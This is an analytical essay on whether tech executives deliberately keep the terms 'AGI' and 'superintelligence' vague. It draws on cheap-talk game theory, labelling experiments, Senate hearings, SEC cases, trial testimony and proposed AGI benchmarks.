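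A reader can spot a motte-and-bailey in a transcript, because the speaker makes at least two claims and goes back to the bolder one. Glosslighting can happen in a single sentence, because one word has two meanings. Showing that it happened requires asking listeners what they took the word to mean.

### When nobody can check the claim

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained why a speaker might be vague even when listeners are not fooled. Their model is known as "cheap talk" because the speaker faces no direct penalty for any message and nobody can verify it.

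Suppose that an executive knows how close her company's best model is to AGI. The truth $t$ lies between 0 (nowhere near) and 1 (fully there), and an investor who doesn't know it considers every value equally likely. After hearing the executive, he chooses how much to invest, $y$, also between 0 and 1. He wants $y$ to equal $t$, and she wants it to be slightly higher, by a bias $b$. Their losses are

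$$L_{\text{investor}} = (y-t)^2, \qquad L_{\text{executive}} = (y-t-b)^2.$$

Both of them know the size of the bias, which is 0.05 here. They talk once, and he is free to ignore her.

The speaker can't credibly tell the listener the exact number, because she wants him to invest more than he would if he knew it. If he believed exact figures, she would say 0.55 when the truth was 0.50. He knows this and would subtract 0.05, so she would say 0.60, and so on until the figures meant nothing. He can still believe broad claims, because exaggerating to the next one up would make him invest more than even she wants.

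Let the claims divide the scale at cut-offs $a_1, a_2$ and so on, with $a_0 = 0$. An investor who hears a claim assumes the middle of its range. At a cut-off, the executive must be indifferent between the claim below and the claim above, so her ideal investment, $a_i + b$, must lie halfway between the two middles:

$$a_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2} + \frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

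Rearranging gives

$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by $4b$, or 0.2. If the lowest has width $w$, three ranges fill the scale when $w + (w+0.2) + (w+0.4) = 1$, which makes $w$ about 0.13. Four ranges can't fit, because $4w + 1.2 = 1$ would make $w$ negative. So the investor can tell at most three claims apart. The wording in the table is only an illustration.

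| Claim | What is true when she makes it | Width of the range | What he invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model is promising" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "We are close to AGI" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "AGI has arrived" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The strongest claim is the vaguest because it covers more than half the scale. An executive at 0.40 on that scale would like the investor to invest 0.45. She says "close to AGI", which leads him to invest 0.30, because the strongest claim would lead him to invest 0.73, which is further from the amount she wants.

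The investor isn't fooled on average, since he knows how little the top claim means, but he does lose information. His average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if the executive stayed silent and zero if he knew the truth. Her average loss is about 0.018, and it would be only 0.0025 if she could prove the exact figure, so in this model she would welcome an honest outside examiner.

If the bias were 0.01, seven claims would be possible, but at 0.25 or more he would learn nothing from her words.

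Real listeners may not be so shrewd. In laboratory versions of this game, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang found in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006) that speakers revealed more of the truth than the model predicts and that listeners relied on them more. When the bias is small, trusting listeners can even do better than shrewd ones. An investor who believed every exact figure would be wrong by at most 0.05, and would lose much less on average than the shrewd investor who hears three vague claims. With a bias of 0.5, the trusting investor would lose twice as much on average as one who ignored the executive.

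Other assumptions fit AI poorly. AGI has no agreed scale from 0 to 1, the executive may not know the truth herself, and the public can't know her bias. She will also speak again next year, so a reputation for exaggeration could hurt her.

### A second audience

Executives rarely speak only to investors. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a public statement can be either more or less believable than a private one.

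The example can also include a regulator, who wants his rules to be as strict as the truth $t$ requires. The executive would like them milder by 0.05. In private, she would exaggerate to the investor and play the model down to the regulator, and each would discount what she said. If both hear the same statement and she cares equally about their decisions, these temptations cancel out, because any exaggeration would bring stricter rules as well as more money. She can then state the exact truth, and both can believe her.

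With these losses, her effective bias in public is the average of her two private ones. If she wanted the rules to be milder by 0.15, the average would be −0.05. Three claims would be possible again, but the most modest would now be the vaguest, with "It's just a tool" covering everything from 0 to 0.53. If the second audience were job applicants whom she wanted to impress by 0.45, the average would reach 0.25, and the investor would learn nothing from her public speech, though he could have learned something from her in private.

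The benefit of a second audience disappears if the two audiences understand the same word differently. Suppose investors take "superintelligence" to mean this year's products, as the US government now does, while a regulator takes it in Bostrom's sense. An executive who announces progress towards superintelligence can then raise money from the investors without alarming the regulator, who thinks she is talking about a distant machine. An ambiguous word lets her tell each audience something different in the same public statement, which a merely vague word would not.

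### What labels do to people

In the experiments closest to these questions, researchers changed a system's name and asked people what they thought of the system. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two of them, run online, mostly with British participants.

In one study, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", with no further description. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "automated system", "algorithm" or "decision support system", and more human-like than most of the other terms. The choice of term explained 18 per cent of the variation in rated competence and 14 per cent in rated human-likeness.

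But the label had no significant effect when the same people judged whether the system could do 13 tasks better than a person, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. On a five-point scale, the largest difference between "artificial intelligence" and another term was 0.14, while ratings differed by up to 1.8 points between tasks. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the system directly with humans made people think of every term as "not a human".

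In the other experiment, 622 people read about an employee called Chris whose work was either assigned or evaluated by a machine or, for one group, by a human manager. The machine's name varied between groups. Calling it "artificial intelligence" made it sound more capable, but people trusted it less than when it was called an "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings when the machine evaluated Chris and the least favourable when it assigned his work.

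Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) later varied the description of a product and not just its name. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, they gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, only some of which used human-like terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 815 Americans, run between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of real articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. One version of the articles kept or added human-like wording, such as a reference to how models "think", and the other replaced it with phrases such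 as "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little difference. The researchers measured 13 attitudes, including views on who is to blame for harm and whether people could lose control of AI. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the attitudes and was inconclusive on the other. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data, because an ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that an effect is absent.

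A fifth group of 97 people read openly alarming articles about AI. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). Their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed. The evidence on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests, because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, always in the same order. This group also had no comparison group of its own.

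Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to a text's claims than to its style, though they note that repeated exposure might still have an effect. This counts against the glosslighting charge, at least for human-like descriptions, because readers did not take away much more from "think" than from "mechanisms". The finding is less informative about AGI, because "AGI has arrived" is itself an alarming or exciting claim and may have more in common with the articles that did change people's minds. None of these experiments tested the words "AGI" or "superintelligence".

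### What the public hears in "AGI" and "superintelligence"

The AIMS survey asked the public about both AGI and superintelligence. It questioned 3,500 people in nationally representative samples in 2021 and 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). According to the Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, the median guesses were two years until AGI, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence. The survey didn't define any of the terms.

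Most experts would find that order strange, since they take AGI to mean roughly human-level AI. Respondents seem to have understood "general" as a lower bar. If so, a listener who learns that AGI has arrived might picture something weaker than the speaker has in mind, while critics of hype usually fear the opposite. Respondents also gave the same date for human-level AI and superintelligence, as if the two were nearly the same thing.

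The Future of Life Institute also surveyed Americans about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, its terms for what are often called AGI and superintelligence. It reports that people recognise AI's general promise but are wary of unchecked progress towards systems meant to compete with or exceed top human experts. That finding is about what people want, so it doesn't show what they think either word means.

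Journalists add to the confusion. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* described a poll question about "super intelligence" as specifically about AGI. A reader would conclude that 63 per cent wanted to ban what OpenAI says it is building, although the question used a different term.

Even "AI" may not mean the same thing to everyone who answers a poll. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter secondraven, describes repeating a poll with 500 US adults and using AI-assisted interviews, which found that they had different things in mind. The newsletter is a weaker source than the academic studies, but its finding fits the Census Bureau's survey, in which more firms answered "do not know" around the time the form began to call AI "Super Intelligence".

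### What senators did with the witnesses' words

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied listeners with power over the companies. She read about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and grouped passages by theme. Senators repeatedly voiced three ideas that industry witnesses put forward: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it are defending American values.

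Her best evidence concerns qualifications that were later dropped. At the hearing in May 2023, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing in the series, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". Altman had been careful, and Blumenthal introduced the vagueness, which neither glosslighting nor the cheap-talk model predicts.

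Leach also notes that the participants never settled on a definition of AI, while one witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, valued success at \$14 quadrillion or more.

Her study can't show that the witnesses changed anyone's mind, because senators may already have picked up these beliefs from the news or their own staff. She chose the themes and examples herself. She counts 21 witnesses when describing her method but 16 in her results, ten of them from industry, so industry's share could be anything from just under half to almost two-thirds. She also writes that Altman was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power. At the same hearing, however, he proposed licences for the most capable models, which could do both.

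### When investors were misled

Investors are the listeners with the strongest legal protection, and US authorities have brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of \$400,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their spending and social media data in its investment models. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

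In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the software removed the need for people to take orders, but human workers had to step in on the great majority of them. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors of more than \$40 million by telling them that AI completed the purchases. According to the indictment, the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically, and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

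In all these cases, the claim could be compared with a fact, such as how many orders a person had typed in, and none depended on whether a system was "AGI" or "superintelligent". US courts generally dismiss investors' lawsuits over puffery, which is optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. An executive who falsely says that software handles 95 per cent of orders can therefore end up in court, while one who says that the AGI era has begun probably can't. So even a scrupulous executive's lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer claim.

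The cases also can't tell us how often vague claims mislead investors, because regulators pursue the ones they can prove.

No experiment seems to have tested how listeners interpret the executives' statements about AGI. Researchers could show one group Brockman's welcome to the AGI era, another group Astra's test scores, and a third group both, then ask everyone which jobs they would trust the model to do. They could also tell half of each group that the speaker owns shares in the company, to see whether people then discount the claim. At least some participants should be professional investors or legislative staff, because the people in the label experiments had no money at stake and were not writing laws.

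## Is the vagueness deliberate?

Vagueness is deliberate only when a speaker chooses it, or refuses to clear it up, because of what she gains. Executives can gain from vague words and run little legal risk by using them, so they have an incentive to be vague. That incentive doesn't show intent, because a speaker can profit from a word that was vague before she used it. The fact that listeners were misled doesn't show intent either, since people also misunderstand honest speakers.

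### What the critics claim

The most common accusation concerns money and accountability. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and a way for executives to avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people offering them, and they cite OpenAI's Charter, Zuckerberg's refusal to give a definition and the \$100 billion profit test. They add that promises of AGI have helped bring about political outcomes such as the Stargate data-centre project and a House of Representatives vote for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

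Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI published the Charter's definition in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit without investors, so the definition didn't suit any obvious economic arrangement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium four weeks after the article appeared.

The journalist Karen Hao makes a related accusation in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI. She thinks the company's mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a way to gather money, talent and power, partly because it is vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret as they need. Her account doesn't require anyone to have planned the vagueness at the start, only that the leaders later found it useful and left it alone.

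AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) explains why OpenAI in particular needed the term AGI. OpenAI had no business model planned in advance, so it pointed the public, partners and investors to its pursuit of AGI. In May 2019 Altman told the news outlet StrictlyVC that OpenAI had no idea how it might one day make money, and that it would build a general AI and then ask it how to earn investors a return. The interview is good evidence that AGI took the place of a business plan, but Altman was open about this, and investors who heard him knew what they were betting on.

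Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, blames a whole system more than particular executives. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people, but what he calls deep hype lasts much longer, because it rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, which nobody can check now. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Venture capital firms gain from these uncertainties, because a vague technology appeals to many kinds of investor and its promoters can recover from a setback by changing the promise, more easily than people selling a narrowly defined product such as insulin.

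He writes, "This ambiguity is no accident," but doesn't test the claim. His paper is theoretical, and he assumes intent from the start by treating hype as something that people "deliberately and strategically" mobilise. Some of the evidence also fits badly. He argues that shifting forecasts often reflect funding cycles, but the first forecast he lists is Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, which Legg was still giving in 2023. He also dates the open letter calling for a pause in AI training to six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, when it came out nearly eight weeks before the testimony.

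People who worry about catastrophe make a different accusation, that mild wording hides how dangerous the goal is. Tegmark made it when he compared Altman to a cocaine salesman. Cotra, the forecaster who debated Narayanan, has a more careful version, which Toner quotes in a 2026 blog post. Cotra complains that "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean very different things to different people. She doesn't accuse anyone of intending this. Chief executives also aren't the only people who use these phrases, since researchers use them in technical definitions.

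Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that talk of extinction is part of the hype, because it makes AI seem powerful and its makers seem like responsible guardians, while Tegmark thinks that Altman plays the danger down. Both could be right about different statements. But anyone who accepts both accusations can treat Altman's warnings of extinction as advertising and his claims that AGI will matter less than people think as attempts to avoid regulation. Nothing he says could then count in his favour, so the critics need evidence other than his statements.

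### Innocent explanations

Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, so she has no obvious reason to protect him. She mostly blames the vagueness on the concept itself, which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. From a distance, people could point at the cloud and understand one another, but today's best models are inside it. They meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Toner thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

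The definitions of AGI are no longer met at the same time because AI systems are better at some skills than others. Toner points out that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Suppose instead that AI reaches human level in mathematical invention in 2025, in using a computer in 2027, in learning on the job in 2031 and in physical work in 2036. Someone who defines AGI by mathematical invention dates it to 2025, someone who requires most of the four skills dates it to 2031, and someone who requires all of them dates it to 2036. Their dates differ by up to eleven years, although nobody has changed a definition.

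Leaders also change their minds. In his case against OpenAI, Musk said he had avoided starting an AI company until 2023 because he feared AI might do more harm than good (Jacobs, *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*). He called his early view that the danger was too great "naïve". That may be true, but he changed his mind at about the time he founded xAI, so the dates can't show whether his new business interest influenced him. He still warns about AI, and said on the witness stand that the biggest risk "would be that AI kills us all" (The Ringer, 2026).

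Executives also tend to describe a goal in terms of what they know. Nadella sells software to businesses and looks for AI's effect on economic output. Zuckerberg runs social networks and imagines a personal assistant. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and compares machines with the brain.

Hanna and Bender cite much the same pattern as evidence of self-interest. Some arithmetic shows how little it can settle. Let $D$ mean that an executive is vague on purpose and $I$ that he is not. Evidence $E$ changes the odds like this:

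$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(I\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid I)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(I)}$$

Suppose that 90 per cent of deliberately vague executives would choose a definition that suits their company, and that 70 per cent of honest ones would too, because they think about AI in terms of their own business. Someone who initially thinks an executive is equally likely to be either, and then learns that the definition suits the company, should raise the probability of deliberate vagueness only from 50 to 56 per cent.

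A memo admitting that the vagueness was deliberate would be much better evidence than a convenient definition. Suppose one in five deliberately vague executives writes such a memo, and one in a thousand honest executives writes something that looks like one. Finding a memo would then raise a 50 per cent estimate that the vagueness is deliberate to over 99 per cent. Finding none would lower it only to 44 per cent, because most deliberately vague executives don't write the plan down. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result. Convenient definitions are weak evidence, so it is better to look at cases where the explanations predict different behaviour.

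### Do definitions move with the money?

If OpenAI kept AGI vague for financial reasons, we would expect its leaders to have made the definition easier to meet while the AGI clause was in force, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. If the term became vaguer only because AI improved, we would expect definitions to have multiplied whether or not a contract depended on them.

OpenAI and Microsoft made their contract's definition of AGI more exact as the sums involved grew because, in Willison's words, the contract needed "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's definition. Altman has both raised and lowered the bar for AGI in his definitions. When he told Forbes early in 2026 that OpenAI had basically built AGI, the contract's AGI clause still applied, and he withdrew the literal claim within days.

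The newsletter Tech Trenches bases its case on two dates. OpenAI stopped tying its payments to AGI on 27 April 2026, and Brockman welcomed the AGI era on 3 September. But OpenAI had more financial reason to claim AGI before April, when a verified declaration would have ended its payments to Microsoft. By September the word had no known effect on any contract, although it could still bring publicity before a stock market listing. The dates fit a weaker claim, that executives speak more freely about AGI when no contract depends on it. Brockman may also have made the statement because OpenAI had just finished a much better model.

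Tech Trenches makes a stronger point when it notes that Astra's launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economic work. The test is presumably GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 and in which experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. That is close to what the Charter's definition requires, so OpenAI announced an AGI era without the measurement most relevant to its own definition. It may have had a poor score to hide, or it may have thought the tasks were out of date.

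Another example is the five-level scale of progress towards AGI that OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024, which did not mark AGI itself. Fortune asked at the time whether AGI was level 4 or an unlisted level 6, and where superintelligence belonged. Marking AGI would have given Microsoft a standard to hold OpenAI to, but it would also have been hard to do in good faith, because the levels describe different kinds of activity.

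The Decoder found it contradictory that leaders who had called AGI "pointless" or "nonsensical" would tie their largest agreements to it. They did contradict themselves, but this is poor evidence of a joint plan to keep the term vague, because the two companies wanted opposite findings from the panel they agreed on in 2025.

### Does the wording tighten under oath?

If executives are vague about AGI by choice, they should become more exact under oath, when a false statement could have consequences for them. An oath shouldn't make them any clearer if AGI is just too blurry to define.

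Musk's statements about Tesla are the best test of whether the vagueness is deliberate. On 4 March 2026 he wrote on X that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI". Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Got Badly Humiliated in Court* (2026) reports that about eight weeks later he testified that "Tesla is not pursuing AGI", and calls this a direct contradiction of the post. Electrek's *Musk’s AI empire is unraveling* (2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Tesla had any concrete plans to pursue AGI, he answered "No." Musk's explanation was that Tesla would probably make AGI in the long term but was not making it now, according to AIChief's *Is Tesla really not working on AGI?*, which summarises The Verge's live coverage.

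Read literally, the two statements are compatible, because the post was about the future. But a Tesla shareholder who read the post would reasonably have assumed that the company was working on AGI. Under oath, Musk became exact about what Tesla was doing and planning, where he could be caught out, but he didn't define AGI any better. He also had another reason to play down Tesla's ambitions in court, because OpenAI's lawyer was trying to show that Musk's companies competed with OpenAI. The oath and this new incentive came at the same time, so it's hard to say which changed his wording.

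OpenAI shows a similar difference between speech and writing. Brockman said that AGI had arrived "for me personally", while the company's written announcement of Astra never called the model AGI. Legal caution probably explains the omission. But even in its 2025 reply to Musk's lawsuit, the company described AGI more loosely than in its contract with Microsoft. So legal risk makes these speakers more careful about what they claim, but it has not led them to define AGI more precisely.

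### Do they correct a flattering mistake?

Altman has a better record of correcting flattering misreadings than his critics suggest, and a speaker who wanted to be misunderstood would leave them alone. On 20 January 2025, after rumours that OpenAI was about to unveil AGI, he wrote on X that the company had not built it and told people to "cut your expectations 100x". Three weeks later he added the footnote distinguishing his everyday definition of AGI from the one in Microsoft's contract. The footnote protected OpenAI from a legal misreading, but the X post corrected a rumour that could only have helped the company's public image.

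Huang's record is worse, because he doesn't seem to have offered a definition even after Marcus complained that Huang's "AGI has arrived" post contained no evidence and no definition. He could have used an existing one, such as his own from 2023, which Astra meets. Musk explained his post about Tesla only after OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with it.

### Emails, diaries and testimony

Belsunces Gonçalves compares AGI with tobacco and climate change, where companies manufactured uncertainty to delay regulation. For tobacco, there is written proof of intent in a 1969 memo by an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, which said "Doubt is our product". Musk's lawsuit made years of OpenAI's and Microsoft's private emails, texts and diaries public, but journalists have reported nothing from them that shows intent nearly as clearly.

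Private documents suggest that OpenAI's founders took AGI seriously. In 2017 emails, Brockman and Sutskever warned that a proposed structure would give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Brockman wondered in a journal whether they really wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". Their private concern over who would control AGI counts against AI Now's description of it as "purely a marketing term", at least for those two men in 2017. The evidence is weaker for Altman, because Brockman and Sutskever also asked in the same emails whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation".

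Microsoft's emails show that its executives doubted AGI was near. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that train AI models. Big Technology reports that Microsoft was partly afraid of losing out to Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest early backer and invested despite its doubts, which weakens the claim that the vagueness of "AGI" brought in the money. Smaller investors may have been less sceptical.

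The testimony about Altman's honesty is more damaging, though it is about other matters. In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk* (World Auto Forum) reports that Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. The lawyer asked Altman whether he misled people in business, and Altman replied, "I do not think so."

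If Murati's account is true, it is a reason to trust Altman less on everything, including AGI. But she described a false statement about a specific fact, which she could check with the lawyers. Her account doesn't show a habit of hiding behind vague words, and if anything it suggests that he doesn't always rely on them.

The lack of discussion of definitions at the trial is also weak evidence that the vagueness is not deliberate, because the judge kept the dangers of AI out of the trial. *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer told her, "We could all die", she ruled that he could not say such things in front of the jury. The lawyers therefore had little chance to ask executives whether they had softened their public warnings.

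Of those inside the industry, Hassabis has come closest to confirming the critics' account. In 2024 he told the Financial Times that the money pouring into AI "brings with it a whole attendant bunch of hype and maybe some grifting", as Quartz reported. *Is AI the new crypto?* (Sloan, 2024) covered the same warning. Hassabis has since said that people have watered down the definition of AGI and that companies' need to raise money drives some of the hype. He is well placed to know, but he was describing other people's motives. He also has an interest in making this criticism, because Google can pay for DeepMind's research out of its profits while its smaller rivals depend on investors.

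### Verdicts case by case

The table separates incentive, effect and intent for the main cases.

| Case | Who gained from loose wording | Effect on listeners | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI clause, 2019–2026 | OpenAI, as long as it alone could declare AGI | The public couldn't tell when Microsoft's rights should end | None; the companies tried twice to make the test firmer |
| Altman's changing definitions | OpenAI, at times | People can't easily compare his forecasts | He admits the inconsistency but no purpose |
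| Musk on Tesla and AGI | Musk, on X and in court | Shareholders could think Tesla was already building AGI | Moderate: he was exact once he was under oath |
| Huang's "AGI has arrived" | Nvidia, through demand for chips | A bold headline with nothing to check | Moderate: he had a definition and did not give it |
| Brockman's "AGI era" | OpenAI, through publicity | Many headlines dropped his qualifications | Moderate: he avoided his company's own definition |
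| Milder talk about AGI's dangers | Companies that want light regulation | Unknown | Weak; the same leaders kept warning about superintelligence |

The AGI clause had the clearest effect on the public. Enlightened Spectator quotes OpenAI's website as once saying that AGI was "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP licensing agreements". That sounded like a guarantee that no investor would own the most powerful AI. But nobody outside OpenAI could have enforced it, and Microsoft later obtained rights to models built after AGI. The clause's drafters probably had no better definition available in 2019, and there is no visible sign that they planned this effect.

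Toner's explanation fits most of Altman's record. His definitions of AGI changed as models improved, he sometimes corrected people who expected too much, and he complained about the word both when doing so could have helped OpenAI against Microsoft and after the companies had dropped the clause. Her account doesn't explain as well why he kept using the word. He called it sloppy and poorly defined for two years, and he could have stopped using it, as Amodei mostly did, or defined it each time. Instead he kept making forecasts about AGI, which brought OpenAI attention. This was at least careless, because he knew the word was poorly defined.

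Brockman's case is the most recent and probably the closest to deliberate vagueness. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, he called AGI fuzzy instead of saying whether Astra met the Charter's definition. He may honestly think that definition no longer fits the way AGI came about, but then he could have told the reporters which one he was using.

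## Can a claim of AGI be made checkable?

If Brockman thought the Charter's definition was out of date, he could have chosen one that researchers had already written. Most of these definitions compare a model with people on a broad set of tests. They specify what to measure more clearly than who should judge the results or what should happen when a model passes.

### Google DeepMind's two attempts

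In 2023, Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that assigns a system a level based on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the top level as outperforming everyone. Morris's team described what a good test of the levels would need but didn't build one.

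Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, took up the testing problem. The group includes Morris and also Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. They divide thinking into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and propose three steps:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that no model can have trained on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
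2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats.

The result is a profile of ten percentages. A system that beats the median person on all ten sounds merely average, but few people could do it. If the faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median on every one would be

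$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but the standard is still well above Altman's "median human".

So far Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of imaginary systems, and they think several faculties, including attention and learning, lack good tests. They don't say which profile would count as AGI. In their view, a clear weakness in one faculty shows that a system lacks human generality, but a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would still need further scrutiny. Their method could therefore refute a claim of AGI but not confirm one.

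### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The paper's 33 co-authors include Bengio, Marcus, Tegmark and Schmidt.

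| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are old for a fast-moving field. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed GPT-5's 57 as the latest score, and there seems to be no official score for Astra. Anyone can produce an unofficial score, because the definition is a list of tasks and not a fixed set of questions. But two graders may disagree, and nobody is responsible for settling the disagreement.

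Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would be hard for such graders to judge, because it depended on software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking workarounds for real abilities, and their main example is using a huge working memory to make up for the lack of a long-term one. They would probably give Astra little credit for memory on this evidence. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it.

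### How forecasters settle the question

A forecast of AGI needs a rule for deciding when it has come true. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses the 100-point score for this. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that a model will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

To score 95, a model must earn at least half the points in every ability, because any nine of the ten abilities contribute at most 90 points. A model could score 90 with no long-term memory.

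The forecasting site Metaculus took a different approach in its 2020 question on "weakly general AI". A single system had to pass four tests:

- convince judges in a typed conversation that it was human, as in a contest called the Loebner Prize
- get at least 90 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance test
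- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The tests in a companion question about a fuller AGI included assembling a model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who were trying to expose the machine.

These rules are much easier to apply than the Charter's definition, and forecasters gain or lose points depending on the outcome. But the rules are now outdated. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and a model could have all four abilities long before anyone tests it on a game from 1984. Passing would also be weaker evidence of AGI than it seemed in 2020, because language models turned out to be good at pronoun puzzles and school mathematics while still failing at much simpler things.

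Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys that asked two similar questions. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, while the date at which full automation of labour became as likely as not was 2116, 69 years later.

### Settling the definition first

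Aguilera Briones, a researcher at a private university in Mexico, proposes examining a definition before using it to judge a model. The method, published in June 2026, asks five things about the definition:

- Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance?
- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
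- Does it specify whom to compare the system with?
- Will the same rule give comparable results over time?

OpenAI's Charter is rated "partial" on all five criteria. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who may change it. These would be good questions to ask about whatever legal definition of Super Intelligence Kratsios proposes.

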